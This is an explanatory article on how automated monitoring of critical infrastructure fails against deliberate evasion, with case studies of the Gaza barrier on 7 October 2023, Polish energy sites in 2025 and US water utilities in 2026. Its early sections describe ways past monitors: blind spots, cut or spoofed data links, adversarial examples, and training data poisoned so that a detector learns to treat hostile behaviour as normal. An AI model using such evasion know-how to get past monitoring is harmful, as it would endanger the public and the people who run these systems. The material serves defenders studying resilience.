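# How well automated monitoring of critical infrastructure withstands people trying to evade it

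## What automated monitoring does and how it can fail

Critical infrastructure is the equipment a country cannot easily do without, such as its power grid, waterworks, airports, borders and seabed cables. Much of it is unattended. A water company, for example, may own hundreds of pumps and tanks across a region and cannot afford an engineer at each, so it relies on automated monitoring. Sensors at each site take measurements, a computer checks them for signs of trouble, and an alarm alerts someone in a control room, who can often respond from there by shutting a valve or sending a patrol.

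Engineers have decades of practice at making automated monitoring systems cope with broken sensors, storms and stray animals. People trying to avoid detection are a different problem, because they can study the system first and then choose where and when to act. *Evasion* means acting so that a monitoring system does not raise an alarm it should raise. It can succeed at any point between the sensor and the person who responds to the alarm.

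### From sensor to response

Some monitoring systems track a physical process, such as the pressure in a pipe, the voltage on a line or the position of a breaker. Their sensors belong to *operational technology*, the computers and devices that run equipment such as pumps and valves. Other systems watch a place. NRC's *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (2023), a draft guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, covers fence-line sensors. A microwave transmitter beams a signal at a receiver, and an intruder who crosses the beam changes the energy that arrives. A taut wire triggers a sensor when somebody bends or cuts it. Light in a fibre-optic cable forms a speckled pattern, which shifts when something presses on the cable. Ports and similar sites often combine several kinds of sensor. ITEA's *Robust and resilience of AI systems report* (2026), from a European research project on AI for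 infrastructure protection, describes platforms that merge video, thermal images and radar with readings from industrial equipment.

Suppose the pressure drops at a remote pumping station. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how the reading would reach an operator. A sensor turns the pressure into a signal and passes it to a *controller*, a small industrial computer on site that reads sensors and operates equipment. The controller manages the local process by itself, while a server in the control centre requests readings from each controller at fixed intervals, for example every 5 or 60 seconds. These travel over a *data link*, the connection that carries readings to a control room and commands back, which may be a radio channel, a telephone line, a cable or a satellite connection. Software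 on the server compares the pressure with the range that engineers have marked as acceptable and shows an alarm on the operator's screen if it is outside that range.

Some software then responds without waiting for a person, as in NIST's example of a rail system that stops a train before it enters a flooded section. In a plain monitoring system, the sensors usually have no direct connection to any machinery, so a person has to read the alarm and respond, for example by sending a guard to a forced door. That person is a *human in the loop*, someone who must approve, or can stop, what an automated system does.

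*Intrusion Detection Systems and Subsystems* (Bowen, Sohinki and Potter, 2017), a technical report for the same nuclear regulator, divides detection at a fence into sensing, communication and assessment, and treats assessment as essential: "Detection without assessment is not considered detection." A sensor alarm doesn't count as a detection until someone judges whether the cause was an intruder or, for example, a deer. A sensor's own success rate is therefore only an upper limit on the success rate of the whole chain.

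Engineers used fixed limits, statistics and simple automatic rules long before machine learning, and some monitoring systems still use nothing else. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber-security agencies, wrote guidance with partners from five other countries that describes where machine learning is now used. Some modern controllers run small pre-trained models that flag unusual readings on the spot. One layer up, models search data from a whole process for early signs of machine failure, and at the site level they predict when equipment will need maintenance. Large language models typically run in the business network, where they may work on data exported from the plant. Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a concept note for a new profile on infrastructure, expect reliance on AI to grow in both office networks and control systems.

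A typical learned component is the *anomaly detector*, a program that learns normal behaviour, scores each new reading for how unusual it is, and raises an alarm when the score passes a *threshold*. Researchers have built several of these to catch process faults and have tried them on model water plants. The *detection rate* (also called recall) is the share of hostile events that raise an alarm, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless events that raise one. Lowering the threshold increases both rates, from zero when the detector flags nothing to 100% when it flags everything, so choosing a threshold means trading missed hostile events against false alarms.

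### Three ways past a monitor

The simplest way to evade a monitor is to exploit a *blind spot*, a place, time or kind of event that its sensors do not cover. Some blind spots are geometric. A microwave beam has dead zones close to its transmitter and receiver, so Bowen and colleagues advise installers to overlap neighbouring beams and level the ground between the posts. Other blind spots depend on the weather. Fog scatters infrared beams and can leave a fence partly unguarded for a morning. Others come from the designers' assumptions about the threat, as when sensors along a fence detect climbers but the intruder comes by air.

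An attacker can also cut the data link or forge the data it carries. Cutting the link may cause *loss of view*, in which operators can no longer see the state of equipment, or *loss of control*, in which they can no longer command it. NIST describes a scenario in which the radio network supporting a transmission grid fails, a large generating unit goes offline because it can't be monitored or controlled, and the resulting imbalance causes a widespread blackout. Operators therefore need a *manual fallback*, which means running equipment by hand, on site, when remote or automatic control fails.

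*Spoofing* means feeding a monitor false readings or a false identity, and an attacker can do it at the sensor or on the link. False readings may hide a change the attacker has already made, or they may provoke operators into doing the damage themselves. NIST lists both among the incidents an operator should expect. Operators can notice a cut link if the system treats a loss of signal as a warning. In its draft guide, the NRC calls for a visible and audible signal when power fails or someone tampers with a sensor circuit. A forged reading gives no such sign, so staff can catch it only by comparing it with something the attacker does not control. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training people to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses.

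Lastly, an attacker can cause the model to make mistakes without tampering with the sensors or the link. An *adversarial example* is an input altered so that a learned model misjudges it. The alteration can be too slight for a person to notice, and ITEA's review reports that the method works on network traffic as well as on images. Somebody with access to the training data can also add records that teach the model to treat hostile behaviour as normal. Fixed rules have a similar weakness, since anyone who knows the limits can try to stay inside them.

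Real attackers can combine these methods. NRC's *Intrusion Detection*, a web page on the security of nuclear sites, instead sorts intruders by whether they use stealth, deceit or force. Sorting attacks by the part of the system that fails shows what needs repair. A better model helps only with misjudged inputs. It can't make up for a missing sensor on a stretch of fence or a cut link.

### Accuracy and robustness

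Developers usually report a detector's accuracy on ordinary data, meaning how often it is right on records similar to its training data. *Robustness* is how much of its performance a detector keeps when someone adapts to defeat it. High accuracy on ordinary data is weak evidence of robustness, because those data don't include attempts to evade the detector by people who have studied it.

Tests of microwave fences in the nuclear industry, which involve no AI, show the gap between detecting a standard target and detecting someone who looks for weak places. Testers pull an aluminium sphere 30 centimetres across through the beam as a stand-in for a small person crawling. Bowen and colleagues recommend thirty trials in each sector, all of which the sensor must detect to show with 95% confidence that it detects at least 90% of crawlers. A sensor that detects exactly 90% would pass all thirty only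 about 4% of the time, so thirty detections in a row are good evidence that the true rate is higher. The sphere makes the test repeatable, and testers aim it at the weak places they know about. To find the others, an operator needs a *red team*, people authorised to attack a system to test its defences. Where a mistake could hurt someone, the team can work on a *testbed*, a real or simulated plant built for experiments.

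Research on learned detectors has a similar gap. ITEA's survey of detectors that combine several kinds of sensor found that work on their trustworthiness mostly concerns faults, such as a camera that drops out or a corrupted stream. Far fewer studies test a coordinated attack on several sensors at once. Standard industrial detectors already degrade sharply when one stream goes missing. The survey recommends publishing a detector's score under attack, and how much that score drops when a sensor fails, alongside its score on clean data.

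*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks on learned models and defences against them. In a separate presentation, Vassilev said that nobody can maximise accuracy and adversarial robustness at the same time, so organisations must decide which matters more for a given use. If this is right, the model with the best published accuracy may be the wrong one for an operator to buy. How much accuracy a particular detector would have to give up for robustness would need to be measured.

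### Why most alarms are false

Hostile events are rare, and rarity spoils even a very good detector. Write *d* for the detection rate, *f* for the false alarm rate and *p* for the share of events that are hostile. Out of all events, a share *dp* are hostile and raise an alarm, while a share *f*(1 − *p*) are harmless and raise one anyway. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

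Take a million events of which ten are hostile, and a detector that catches 99% of hostile events and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On average it catches 9.9 of the ten. It also flags 1% of the other 999,990, which comes to about 10,000 false alarms. So about one alarm in a thousand is real. (A detector that never raised an alarm at all would be right about 999,990 of the million events. By plain accuracy it would beat the other one easily, which is a good reason to distrust plain accuracy.)

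Catching every hostile event would hardly help, since it would add a tenth of an alarm to the 9.9. Nearly everything depends on the false alarm rate:

| False alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |

The argument comes from computer security. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small office network that logs a million records a day, twenty of which belong to intrusions. With perfect detection and one false alarm per 100,000 records, two thirds of the alarms would be real. If the detection rate were a more realistic 70%, the share would still be 58%. But with one false alarm per 1,000 records, only about 2% of the alarms would be real even with perfect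 detection, and Axelsson thought nobody would then respond to the alarms. Axelsson acknowledged that the frequencies were assumptions, and the prediction about staff was an opinion not backed by an experiment. The arithmetic applies to any detector of rare events, from a tripwire to a learned model.

For perimeter fences, Bowen and colleagues distinguish nuisance alarms, which come from wind, wildlife or passing traffic, from false alarms, which the equipment itself generates. The false alarm rate *f* covers both. The NRC's draft guide sets a design goal of at most one of each per zone per day, and advises zones of no more than about 100 metres. A ten-kilometre perimeter with 100 zones could meet that goal and still send guards 200 unwanted alarms a day, or about one every seven minutes. According to ITEA's review, attackers can also manipulate inputs to make a model produce large numbers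 of false alarms.

A detector whose alarms are mostly false can still be useful. In the worked example, it narrows the search from one event in 100,000 to one in about 1,000, which is worthwhile if a glance at a camera image settles each case. The value of *p* also changes with circumstances, so an alarm is more likely to be real on a night when the police expect a raid. The operator needs a quick second check whose errors are independent of the detector's.

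### When two sensors fail together

Adding a second sensor can greatly reduce missed events if the two sensors fail independently, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely. If each sensor misses 10% of hostile events and an alarm from either is enough, both miss the same event 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), an American military design manual, does the same calculation for a fibre-optic sensor on a fence and a buried cable, each with a 5% miss rate, and gets 0.25%. The manual rightly presents this as an academic example with convenient numbers, since the calculation is reliable only if the assumption of independence holds.

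Without that assumption, the chance that both fail is the chance that one fails times the chance that the other fails *given that the first has failed*. Suppose that, mostly because of fog, the second sensor misses half of what the first misses. The pair then misses 10% × 50% = 5%. If fog always makes both fail together, the pair misses 10% and the second sensor adds nothing. For this reason the NRC's draft guide calls for combined sensors to use dissimilar detection techniques. ITEA's report similarly recommends radar beside cameras, since radar keeps working in fog and darkness. Even a well-chosen pair can miss more than calculated, because the 10% is an average over ordinary days and an intruder can wait for a day when the sensors perform badly.

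An operator who adds a second sensor has to choose between missing fewer hostile events and raising fewer false alarms. If each sensor wrongly flags 1% of harmless events, independently of the other, accepting an alarm from either one nearly doubles the false alarm rate, to about 2%. Requiring both to agree cuts it to 0.01%, but the pair then catches only 90% × 90% = 81% of hostile events.

Independent sensors can still fail together if they all report over the same link. If the link has a chance *c* of being down when an attack comes, the pair misses a share *c* + (1 − *c*) × 1% of attacks, which is 10.9% for *c* = 10%. Adding sensors cannot push that figure below *c*. If the attacker cuts the link first, *c* is 100% and the control room receives nothing. Something close to this happened at the Gaza border barrier on 7 October 2023, where attackers knocked out communication towers that many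 cameras and sensors depended on.

The standard fix is to add a second route for the alarms, which *UFC 4-021-02NF* recommends for large critical systems. This restores the gain only if the two routes share no mast, power supply or password. NIST says that designers of remote-control systems usually build in a good deal of redundancy, but cautions that it may not be enough against a malicious attack. Redundancy protects well against accidents because they seldom disable both copies at once, but an attacker can deliberately disable both.

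## The Gaza border barrier on 7 October 2023

Israel finished a new barrier around the Gaza Strip in December 2021. Less than two years later Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, sent thousands of fighters through it in one morning. About 1,200 people died in Israel and the attackers took 251 hostages. The war that Israel then launched in Gaza had killed more than 48,000 Palestinians by February 2025, according to Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025). The barrier had cameras, radars, buried sensors and observation balloons, so its monitoring should have kept working after losing any one of them, but the attackers disabled much of it.

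Most of the evidence comes from the Israeli army's investigations of itself, which it began to publish in February 2025, and from reporters who interviewed survivors and bereaved families. Lappin, in *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*, describes an expert panel under a retired general, Sami Turgeman, that reviewed 25 of the army's inquiries. Ynet reported that the panel rated nine as thorough, eleven as partial and five as unfit to learn from. The inquiry into how the army meant to defend the border was rated thorough, but the one into the night before the attack was rated unfit to learn from.

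### What Israel built

Israel National News' *Israel-Gaza border barrier completed* reprinted the Defence Ministry's list of the barrier's five parts: an underground wall with sensors, a "smart" fence more than six metres high, a sea barrier with a remotely controlled weapon, an array of radars and cameras, and command rooms. The barrier ran for about 65 kilometres, took three and a half years to build and cost 3.5 billion shekels, or about $1.1 billion. Most of the money was spent on the underground part, according to Globes' *Israel's defense undone by reliance on technology*, because Hamas fighters had come through tunnels in the 2014 war. Above ground, Israel reused the design of the fence that had stopped migrants on its border with Egypt.

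Observation balloons gave a deeper view into Gaza, and gun stations along the fence let soldiers fire from a distance. Lookouts, mostly young women doing their military service, watched the footage. At Nahal Oz, a base less than a kilometre from the fence, they sat in a windowless room and followed live video around the clock, as Michigan Public (2016) had described.

Accounts of how soldiers used the guns suggest that they were remotely operated, although writers often call them autonomous. New Lines Magazine's *How Changes in the Israeli Military Led to the Failure* refers to "autonomous weapons systems", and Elcano Royal Institute's *Guard down* to automated machine guns. But the army told bereaved families that an officer in the control room at Nahal Oz tried to shoot at the attackers from there, according to BBC's *Six hours at hands of Hamas*, and The Times of Israel's *Troops recount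 rockets forced them to hide, blinding the IDF* describes the guns as remotely operated. A soldier had to find the target on a screen and fire, so the gun could not be used without the camera, the data link and the control room.

AI played little part in the failure. Although the army was enthusiastic about AI, people judged the video that morning, and no published finding attributes the failure to a learned model misreading it. The case still matters for AI monitoring, because a model analysing the same video would have needed the same cameras, towers and control rooms.

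### The attack the army expected

The army designed the barrier to control mass protests and stop small groups of infiltrators, not a large surprise attack, its inquiry acknowledged, according to Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025). Zitun reports in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*, which covers the main inquiries, that Southern Command, the headquarters responsible for Gaza, had assumed a worst case of about 70 infiltrators at two places. Around 5,000 came, which was about seventy times as many. DW gives a different planning figure of up to eight crossing points, whereas Hamas had more than 60 routes.

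The attack was so large that the border lookouts and Israel's rocket defence could both have worked as intended and still been overwhelmed. A survivor told the BBC that each lookout on shift at Nahal Oz saw between two and five breaches in her own stretch of fence. According to Carchidi (2023), in *The October 7 Hamas attack*, Hamas had fired at most 470 rockets in a day in earlier fighting, but that morning it fired about 3,000 in twenty minutes.

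In line with intelligence assessments, the army also assumed that Hamas would not start a war without some warning, which would give commanders time to reinforce the border. On that assumption, the barrier only had to deal with small incidents. Israel did have a document, which it called "Jericho Wall", describing a large Hamas invasion. A general ordered preparations based on it in July 2022, but the order had no effect, and the chief of staff first heard of the document two weeks after the attack.

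The underground barrier's success may have made a surface attack more attractive to Hamas. Zitun reports that Israel's defences forced Hamas to find ways in that did not depend on tunnels. The surface fence had received the smaller share of the money, and its design had worked against unarmed people trying to slip across. Yehoshua Kalisky, a researcher at Tel Aviv's Institute for National Security Studies, told Globes that planners had in mind an incident in which Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, crossed a high fence with a ladder, and that they did not imagine anyone would break through with heavy machinery.

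### The morning at Nahal Oz

The best-documented failure was at Nahal Oz, where the army's investigators had footage of almost every moment. The times below come from the BBC's account and from the investigators' findings as reported in Ynet's *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts*.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4:00 | Headquarters hear of two breaches in the fence near the base; nobody fully analyses them |
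| 6:29 | A heavy rocket barrage begins |
| 6:31 | A lookout reports the first group of attackers before they get through the fence |
| 6:33 | Another lookout reports the first explosion at the fence |
| 6:38 | A third lookout reports a new breach and a large group about a kilometre from the base |
| 6:42 | The lookouts' commander gives all forces a full picture, and reserves set out for the base |
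| Soon after 7:00 | Attackers reach the control room, and the lookouts leave their screens |
| About 11:00 | The power fails and the control room's electric door locks release |

In the narrow sense, the attackers did not evade the monitor, which raised the alarm about two minutes before the first explosion at the fence. The lookouts kept reporting while gunmen drove towards them. But the army lost its view of what came next when attackers used drones and gunfire to disable cameras, gun stations and communication towers, and the screens at Nahal Oz started to go dark. The balloon there would have given another view, but it was one of three along the border that were not working. The three had failed some weeks earlier, according to Globes, and the army had put off repairs until after the holidays. A bereaved father told the BBC that soldiers at Nahal Oz expected a repair on Sunday, the day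 after the attack.

The Nahal Oz base had only 162 people that morning, about half its weekday strength, because a policy let troops go home at weekends. Half of those present were fighters, and a single sentry guarded the whole base. The battalion had practised for raids on a neighbouring outpost but never for an attack on the base itself. The army had protected the control room against rockets and mortars but had no plan to defend it against people on foot. Fifty-three soldiers died at the base, sixteen of them lookouts. The first special-forces reinforcements arrived at about 1:30 in the afternoon, seven hours after the first report from the lookouts watching the screens.

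The same thing happened one level up when Hamas attacked the headquarters of the Gaza Division, which ran the whole border. The army's first report described the division as "effectively defeated for several hours", according to BBC's *Israel's military failed to protect civilians*. Generals further away did not realise this at first, so they did not know where to send help. According to Ynet's *‘Can you guarantee it won't happen again?’*, one internal report estimated that hundreds of troops could have reached the border by 9:00 instead of 11:00. The division's commander still denies that it collapsed, but nobody disputes that help came late.

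### Why the sensors failed together

The barrier combined different kinds of sensor, as is usually advised, but the attackers exploited weaknesses the sensors shared. The cameras and gun stations stood in fixed positions in view of Gaza, and Avner Barnea, a former officer of Israel's internal security service, told Globes that everyone knew where they were. Many depended on the same communication towers. The pictures went to control rooms in a few bases close to the fence, which the attackers also stormed. Extra sensors of any kind would have added almost nothing once the towers were down and the control rooms were under attack.

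Some of the attackers crossed on paragliders, which are hard for air-defence radar to detect because they fly low and slowly. The Turgeman panel later found that the air force had not developed a response to low-altitude threats.

A lost camera feed can itself be a warning, one that an attacker can't easily avoid giving. A single camera failure is usually just a fault, but dozens within minutes along many kilometres of border would be very hard to explain except as an attack. To recognise this, someone has to see all the losses together from a place the attackers have not reached. In Lappin's *'There was no focal point on Oct. 7'*, a former commander of Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, blames the lack of such a place, calling the absence of a central alert mechanism a critical factor.

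Even perfect surveillance would have left soldiers very little time to respond. An alarm helps only if responders can arrive before intruders reach their goal, so the fence had to delay attackers for longer than soldiers needed to get there. At Nahal Oz, the defence at the gate gave way about half an hour after the first lookout's report. Israel Ziv, a retired general and former head of the army's operations division, told the BBC that trucks could push the fence over and that even a modest minefield would have delayed Hamas for hours. His estimate of hours may be too optimistic, but he is right that cameras do not slow attackers.

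### The warnings from the screens

For months before the attack, lookouts reported practice raids, mock hostage-taking and farmers behaving oddly, according to a BBC report reprinted as The Namibian's *They were Israel's 'eyes on the border'*. The Australian Jewish News' *Warnings unheeded* says that at least three months before the attack, soldiers at Nahal Oz reported that Hamas was training several times a day and was digging holes and placing explosives along the border. The soldiers say nobody acted on these reports. Infantry at the base were also worried, and grew more worried when the border suddenly went quiet in the last few days before the attack.

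One of the army's core inquiries found that nobody had detected any sign of the attack in advance, even at the lowest level of intelligence, which is hard to reconcile with the lookouts' warnings. It may have meant signs of an attack on that particular date, since the army's inquiries also list at least ten warning signs over two years. The investigators at Nahal Oz stated that the lookouts had clearly warned of the threat, but they did not examine how commanders had handled the reports and said this should be investigated separately. The claim that the warnings were dismissed therefore rests on what soldiers and families told reporters. Their accounts to several news organisations agree, which makes the main point credible even if particular conversations remain uncertain.

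The simplest explanation for why commanders ignored such reports is that they had already decided Hamas did not want a war. The arithmetic of rare events applies to people as well as to machines, so a commander who puts the chance of an invasion near zero will take almost any report of preparations for a false alarm, however good the lookout. Analysts made this worse by paying more attention to Hamas's intentions than to its capabilities. According to DW, the inquiry found that nobody had discussed the question "what if we're wrong?"

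Giora Eiland, a retired general, told Globes that even a low estimate of the chance of an attack can justify acting. If the noises on Friday night suggested only a 10% chance, waking the troops at four in the morning, putting them in position and keeping an aircraft in the air for a few hours would take little effort and might prevent enormous harm. This argument works well for a single night, but it is weaker if the signs appear every week, because troops who are repeatedly woken for nothing become tired and sceptical.

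Hamas also made its preparations look ordinary. It operated in plain sight of the cameras for weeks, which Ziv believes was a deliberate attempt to "normalise things". On the morning of the attack, a lookout saw fighters moving about and thought it was a change of shift. An anomaly detector trained on the same weeks of video would probably have learned to treat the drills as normal, so it is unlikely to have done better than the lookouts, who found the drills suspicious.

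Warning signs did not reach the people who needed them. Hamas had tested explosives on the fence before the attack. Southern Command did not recognise the tests as preparation and did not tell the Defence Ministry directorate in charge of the barrier, according to Báo Mới's *Israel nâng cấp hàng rào biên giới Gaza*, a summary of reporting in The Jerusalem Post. The night before the attack, intelligence officers noticed that Hamas members had switched on Israeli SIM cards. To protect its sources, the army kept that night's warning signs from the battalions on the border, so the lookouts began their shift without knowing about them.

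The lookouts' main difficulty was their lack of authority, rather than the loss of concentration that can come from watching screens for hours. They could report what they saw but could not order a patrol or raise the level of alert, and the people who could did not believe them. Roni Lifshitz, a former observer, told NBC News that being valued "just a little" more might have changed the outcome (NBC Los Angeles, *They were Israel's eyes on the border*).

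### Did Israel trust technology too much?

Many critics think the army relied too much on the barrier's technology, and some said so before the attack. Colonel Yehuda Vach wrote in an army journal in 2019 that the fence "creates an illusion" of safety. Barnea writes in Globes that monitors led commanders to expect a warning from the equipment, and that nobody imagined an enemy might disable it. Some of the army's findings support this criticism. Zitun reports that confidence in the barrier led the army to post fewer troops on the border, and the Center for Israel Education lists "overreliance on technological surveillance" among the army's conclusions.

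Others blame the army rather than the technology. Carchidi, writing two weeks after the attack, argued that the sensors and towers had done what they were built to do, and that the failure lay in planning: too few soldiers, no backup and a mistaken view of the enemy. Rimer, in *October 7 failure*, also blames the high command and its misuse of technology. Gilad (2024), in *Analyzing the Technological Security Components*, accepts that the army neglected to make its systems resilient, but does not count this as a fault in the technology itself. Rimer is a consultant on AI and security, and Gilad runs a group that promotes security technology, so neither is disinterested. According to UA.News' *Israel begins upgrading barrier on Gaza border*, the General Staff's inquiries similarly concluded that the fence had done all its designers intended, which was to mark the border, delay infiltrators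 and signal their attempts.

The two sides agree on nearly all the facts but disagree over whether the border would have been so thinly staffed without the barrier. Mosaic's *The Israeli Army Is Fundamentally Changing How It Defends Israel* (2024) counts four battalions on the Gaza border that morning. There might have been as few without the barrier, because the army considered Hamas a secondary threat, violence was rising in the West Bank, and three months before the attack the prime minister had ordered the army to concentrate on Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank. Carchidi leaves the question open but suggests that confidence in the equipment may have made it easier to move the soldiers elsewhere. The finding Zitun reports is stronger evidence than either side had in 2023, and it favours the critics on this point.

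The claim that the technology worked also needs a qualification. A camera that films well until somebody shoots at it has met its specification, but that specification is inadequate for detecting an armed attack. People chose the specification, so the fault is still human. The reply is most useful for its advice about repairs, because better cameras on the same towers, feeding the same exposed rooms, would have failed in much the same way.

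### The border by 2026

The army's first response was to add soldiers, and by March 2024 it planned to at least double the number of battalions on the border. It also planned to let troops control the surveillance systems from several places at once, according to Daily Alert, which would keep the systems usable if one control room were lost. In January 2025 it announced 14 new outposts along the border. i24NEWS's *Tsahal dévoile sa nouvelle stratégie pour prévenir les infiltrations depuis Gaza* described this as a move away from relying on technology for everything.

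The line of defence then moved into Gaza. By October 2026 the army held about 64% of the territory, with two divisions and about 30 outposts, according to Ynet's *IDF advances Yellow Line deeper into Gaza, Palestinian reports say*. The edge of this area, the "Yellow Line", began as a temporary ceasefire boundary, and the army has been building a second barrier along it. Satellite images showed more than 23 kilometres of earthworks by July 2026, JNS's *Israel builds new barrier along Gaza’s ‘yellow line’* reported, and the army has since completed a ditch and embankment in the south.

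Towns near the border have their own defences again. Local squads now train eight times a year instead of twice and have drones, and regional centres watch the towns' cameras around the clock, according to JNS's *3 years after Oct. 7, Israel has overhauled the defense*. The army has also had the cameras' passwords changed and their security checked, because attackers broke into some of them on 7 October.

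Holding so much ground strains the army, which has added about 30 battalions since the war began and lengthened compulsory service to 32 months. Ynet notes that nobody knows how long it can sustain this. Holding the ground has also brought American pressure over captured land in Lebanon and made relations with Arab states more difficult.

Israel has been rebuilding the old fence since autumn 2026, adding stronger gates, protected crossings for troops, defences against low-flying drones and new early-warning systems. Some of these changes address the failures of 2023, most clearly the drone defences. Critics quoted in the Israeli press doubt that the work addresses the other failures, and better early warning will still help only if commanders are willing to believe it.

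## Lost remote control at Polish energy sites in 2025 and American water utilities in 2026

Hamas had to send drones and gunmen to the Gaza barrier's towers to disable its surveillance. Intruders who attacked Polish energy sites in December 2025 and American water utilities in July 2026 used the internet to cut operators off from their equipment. Water pressure fell in some American towns. Both campaigns broke the connections that an AI monitor would need, without having to fool an AI model.

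### How an unattended site reports to a control room

Electricity from a Polish wind or solar farm passes through a substation, where a transformer raises its voltage to 110 kilovolts for the regional grid. The substation is normally unstaffed. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, describes how the regional grid company operates it remotely. A controller on site sends readings to the company's control room and carries out the commands it receives. Separate devices called protection relays detect and isolate electrical faults.

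A substation typically has a main link to the control room and a backup, and one of them is often a mobile-phone connection. Grid companies usually require this traffic to cross a simple serial line, so that someone who breaks into a substation can't easily reach the company's own network. The farms in this case also had a maintenance connection, which let engineers log in from the internet through a firewall and gave much wider access.

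American water utilities use similar arrangements. In Plymouth, Minnesota, controllers track water levels, pressure, pumps and alarms and report over the mobile network, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). Some controllers only report, so if one fails, the site keeps working but operators can't monitor it. Others also start and stop pumps, so losing one can interrupt the water supply.

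### Poland, 29 December 2025

The attacks took place on 29 December, during frost and snowstorms. The intruder entered the farms through the maintenance connections, which required a password but no second proof of identity. Companies in this industry often reuse the same accounts at several sites, so one stolen password may have given access to many of them. Many devices still had their factory passwords. The intruder damaged controllers so they no longer started, and changed the settings of other equipment to slow repairs.

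At least 30 wind and solar farms lost contact with the grid companies. They kept generating electricity because the turbines and panels did not need the damaged controllers, which handled communication and remote commands. CERT Polska judged that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 had stopped.

That is reassuring about an attack on 30 farms on one day, but less so about a larger attack or a day with little spare capacity. The intruder had enough access to put generation at risk and in two cases also disabled protection relays. So the farms kept running partly because the intruder didn't stop them, whether by choice or for lack of knowledge.

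Several substations had a local computer that displayed the state of the equipment. Where that computer had a unique password, the intruder tried to break in and failed, so the computer survived.

The same attacker also targeted a combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The intruder tried to run a *wiper*, a program that destroys data, on computers across the company's network. Security software that monitors each computer for suspicious behaviour detected and blocked the wiper.

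This was the clearest success for automated detection in either campaign, but it came at the last moment. An intruder had been in the network between March and July, when the same software flagged a probable attempt to steal passwords. In late July the intruder still copied the company's entire account database. The evidence suggests the same person came back at the end of the year, but CERT Polska could not fully confirm it.

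Much of this activity resembled office work. The early exploration happened mostly in business hours, and the later intruder avoided detection partly by using the same standard tools that administrators use every day. A wiper is much easier to recognise, because hardly any legitimate program destroys files on many computers at once. Software that catches the wiper may therefore still miss the months of preparation.

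### The second heat plant

At about 7:00 the same morning, a steam turbine and a water treatment system stopped at a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people, and the plant could no longer produce heat and power together. Contractors were doing maintenance there, so the staff assumed that one of them had made a mistake and reported the event for information only. CERT Polska knew about the other attacks and investigated the event as a possible attack. The investigation took more than three months, and in August 2026 CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* confirmed that it was an attack.

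The staff's assumption was reasonable, since contractor mistakes are far more common than sabotage. But it was wrong, and the staff had no way of knowing that somebody was attacking dozens of other energy sites that morning. Only an organisation that receives reports from many sites can notice when sabotage has become more likely. CERT Polska therefore wants operators to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks.

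The intruder had reached the plant from a wind farm. The farm's mobile router connected it to a private mobile network, a kind of link that substations often keep as a backup. The grid company ran this network for its remote sites and kept it apart from the public internet, but its settings let any device on it contact any other. One of those devices was a controller at the heat plant that still had its factory password and was also connected to the plant's control network. As far as CERT Polska knows, nobody had used this route in a real attack before.

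The intruder explored the plant's network for a week before the attack. On the day of the attack, they were in the network from about 5:30 to 10:10. Staff began repairs at about 7:30, while the intruder was still in the network. They reset the locked controllers and loaded backup copies of the programs, so the outage was short and no customer lost heat or electricity. The resets also erased the controllers' logs, and the intruder destroyed the device they had used to get in, so investigators had to reconstruct the route from the mobile operator's records and other traces.

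### The American water utilities

On 26 and 27 July 2026 intruders attacked more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. A 30 July alert from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), reported affected utilities in at least seven states. The intruders changed the passwords and network addresses of controllers that anyone could reach from the internet. Operators could no longer monitor their equipment, and in some cases could no longer control it. Some utilities reported flooding or a loss of pressure. Pressure loss is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes.

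By 10 August the attacks had spread to at least a dozen states, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026). Paganini (2026), in *CISA Warns Water Utilities*, put the number of affected systems at more than 100, which is well under 1% of the over 150,000 water systems in the United States.

In Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people, a plant operator noticed on Monday morning that the water tower needed refilling but the well wasn't working. "There was power — but there was no controls," the mayor told MPR News' *Cyberattack targets Minnesota cities' water systems* (2026). The city announced at 9:34 that the plant was offline for an unknown reason, and the plant was running again just under two hours later, according to CBS News' *Cyberattack briefly shuts down Braham water plant*. Staff took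 about 90 minutes to isolate the affected system, restore a backup and restart the plant. The town's two-person department then ran the plant by hand, off the internet, according to University of Minnesota's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026).

In the meantime, Braham relied on the water in its tower. The city asked residents to use less, but the tower usually holds two days' supply, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*, so a two-hour outage would use about 4% of it. The margin was smaller than this suggests, because the tower was already due for a refill and the well may have stopped hours before the operator noticed. The city's administrator also said that staff can change the chemical doses only from inside the plant, WNOV (2026) reported. An intruder on the internet could therefore interrupt the water supply but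 not alter the doses.

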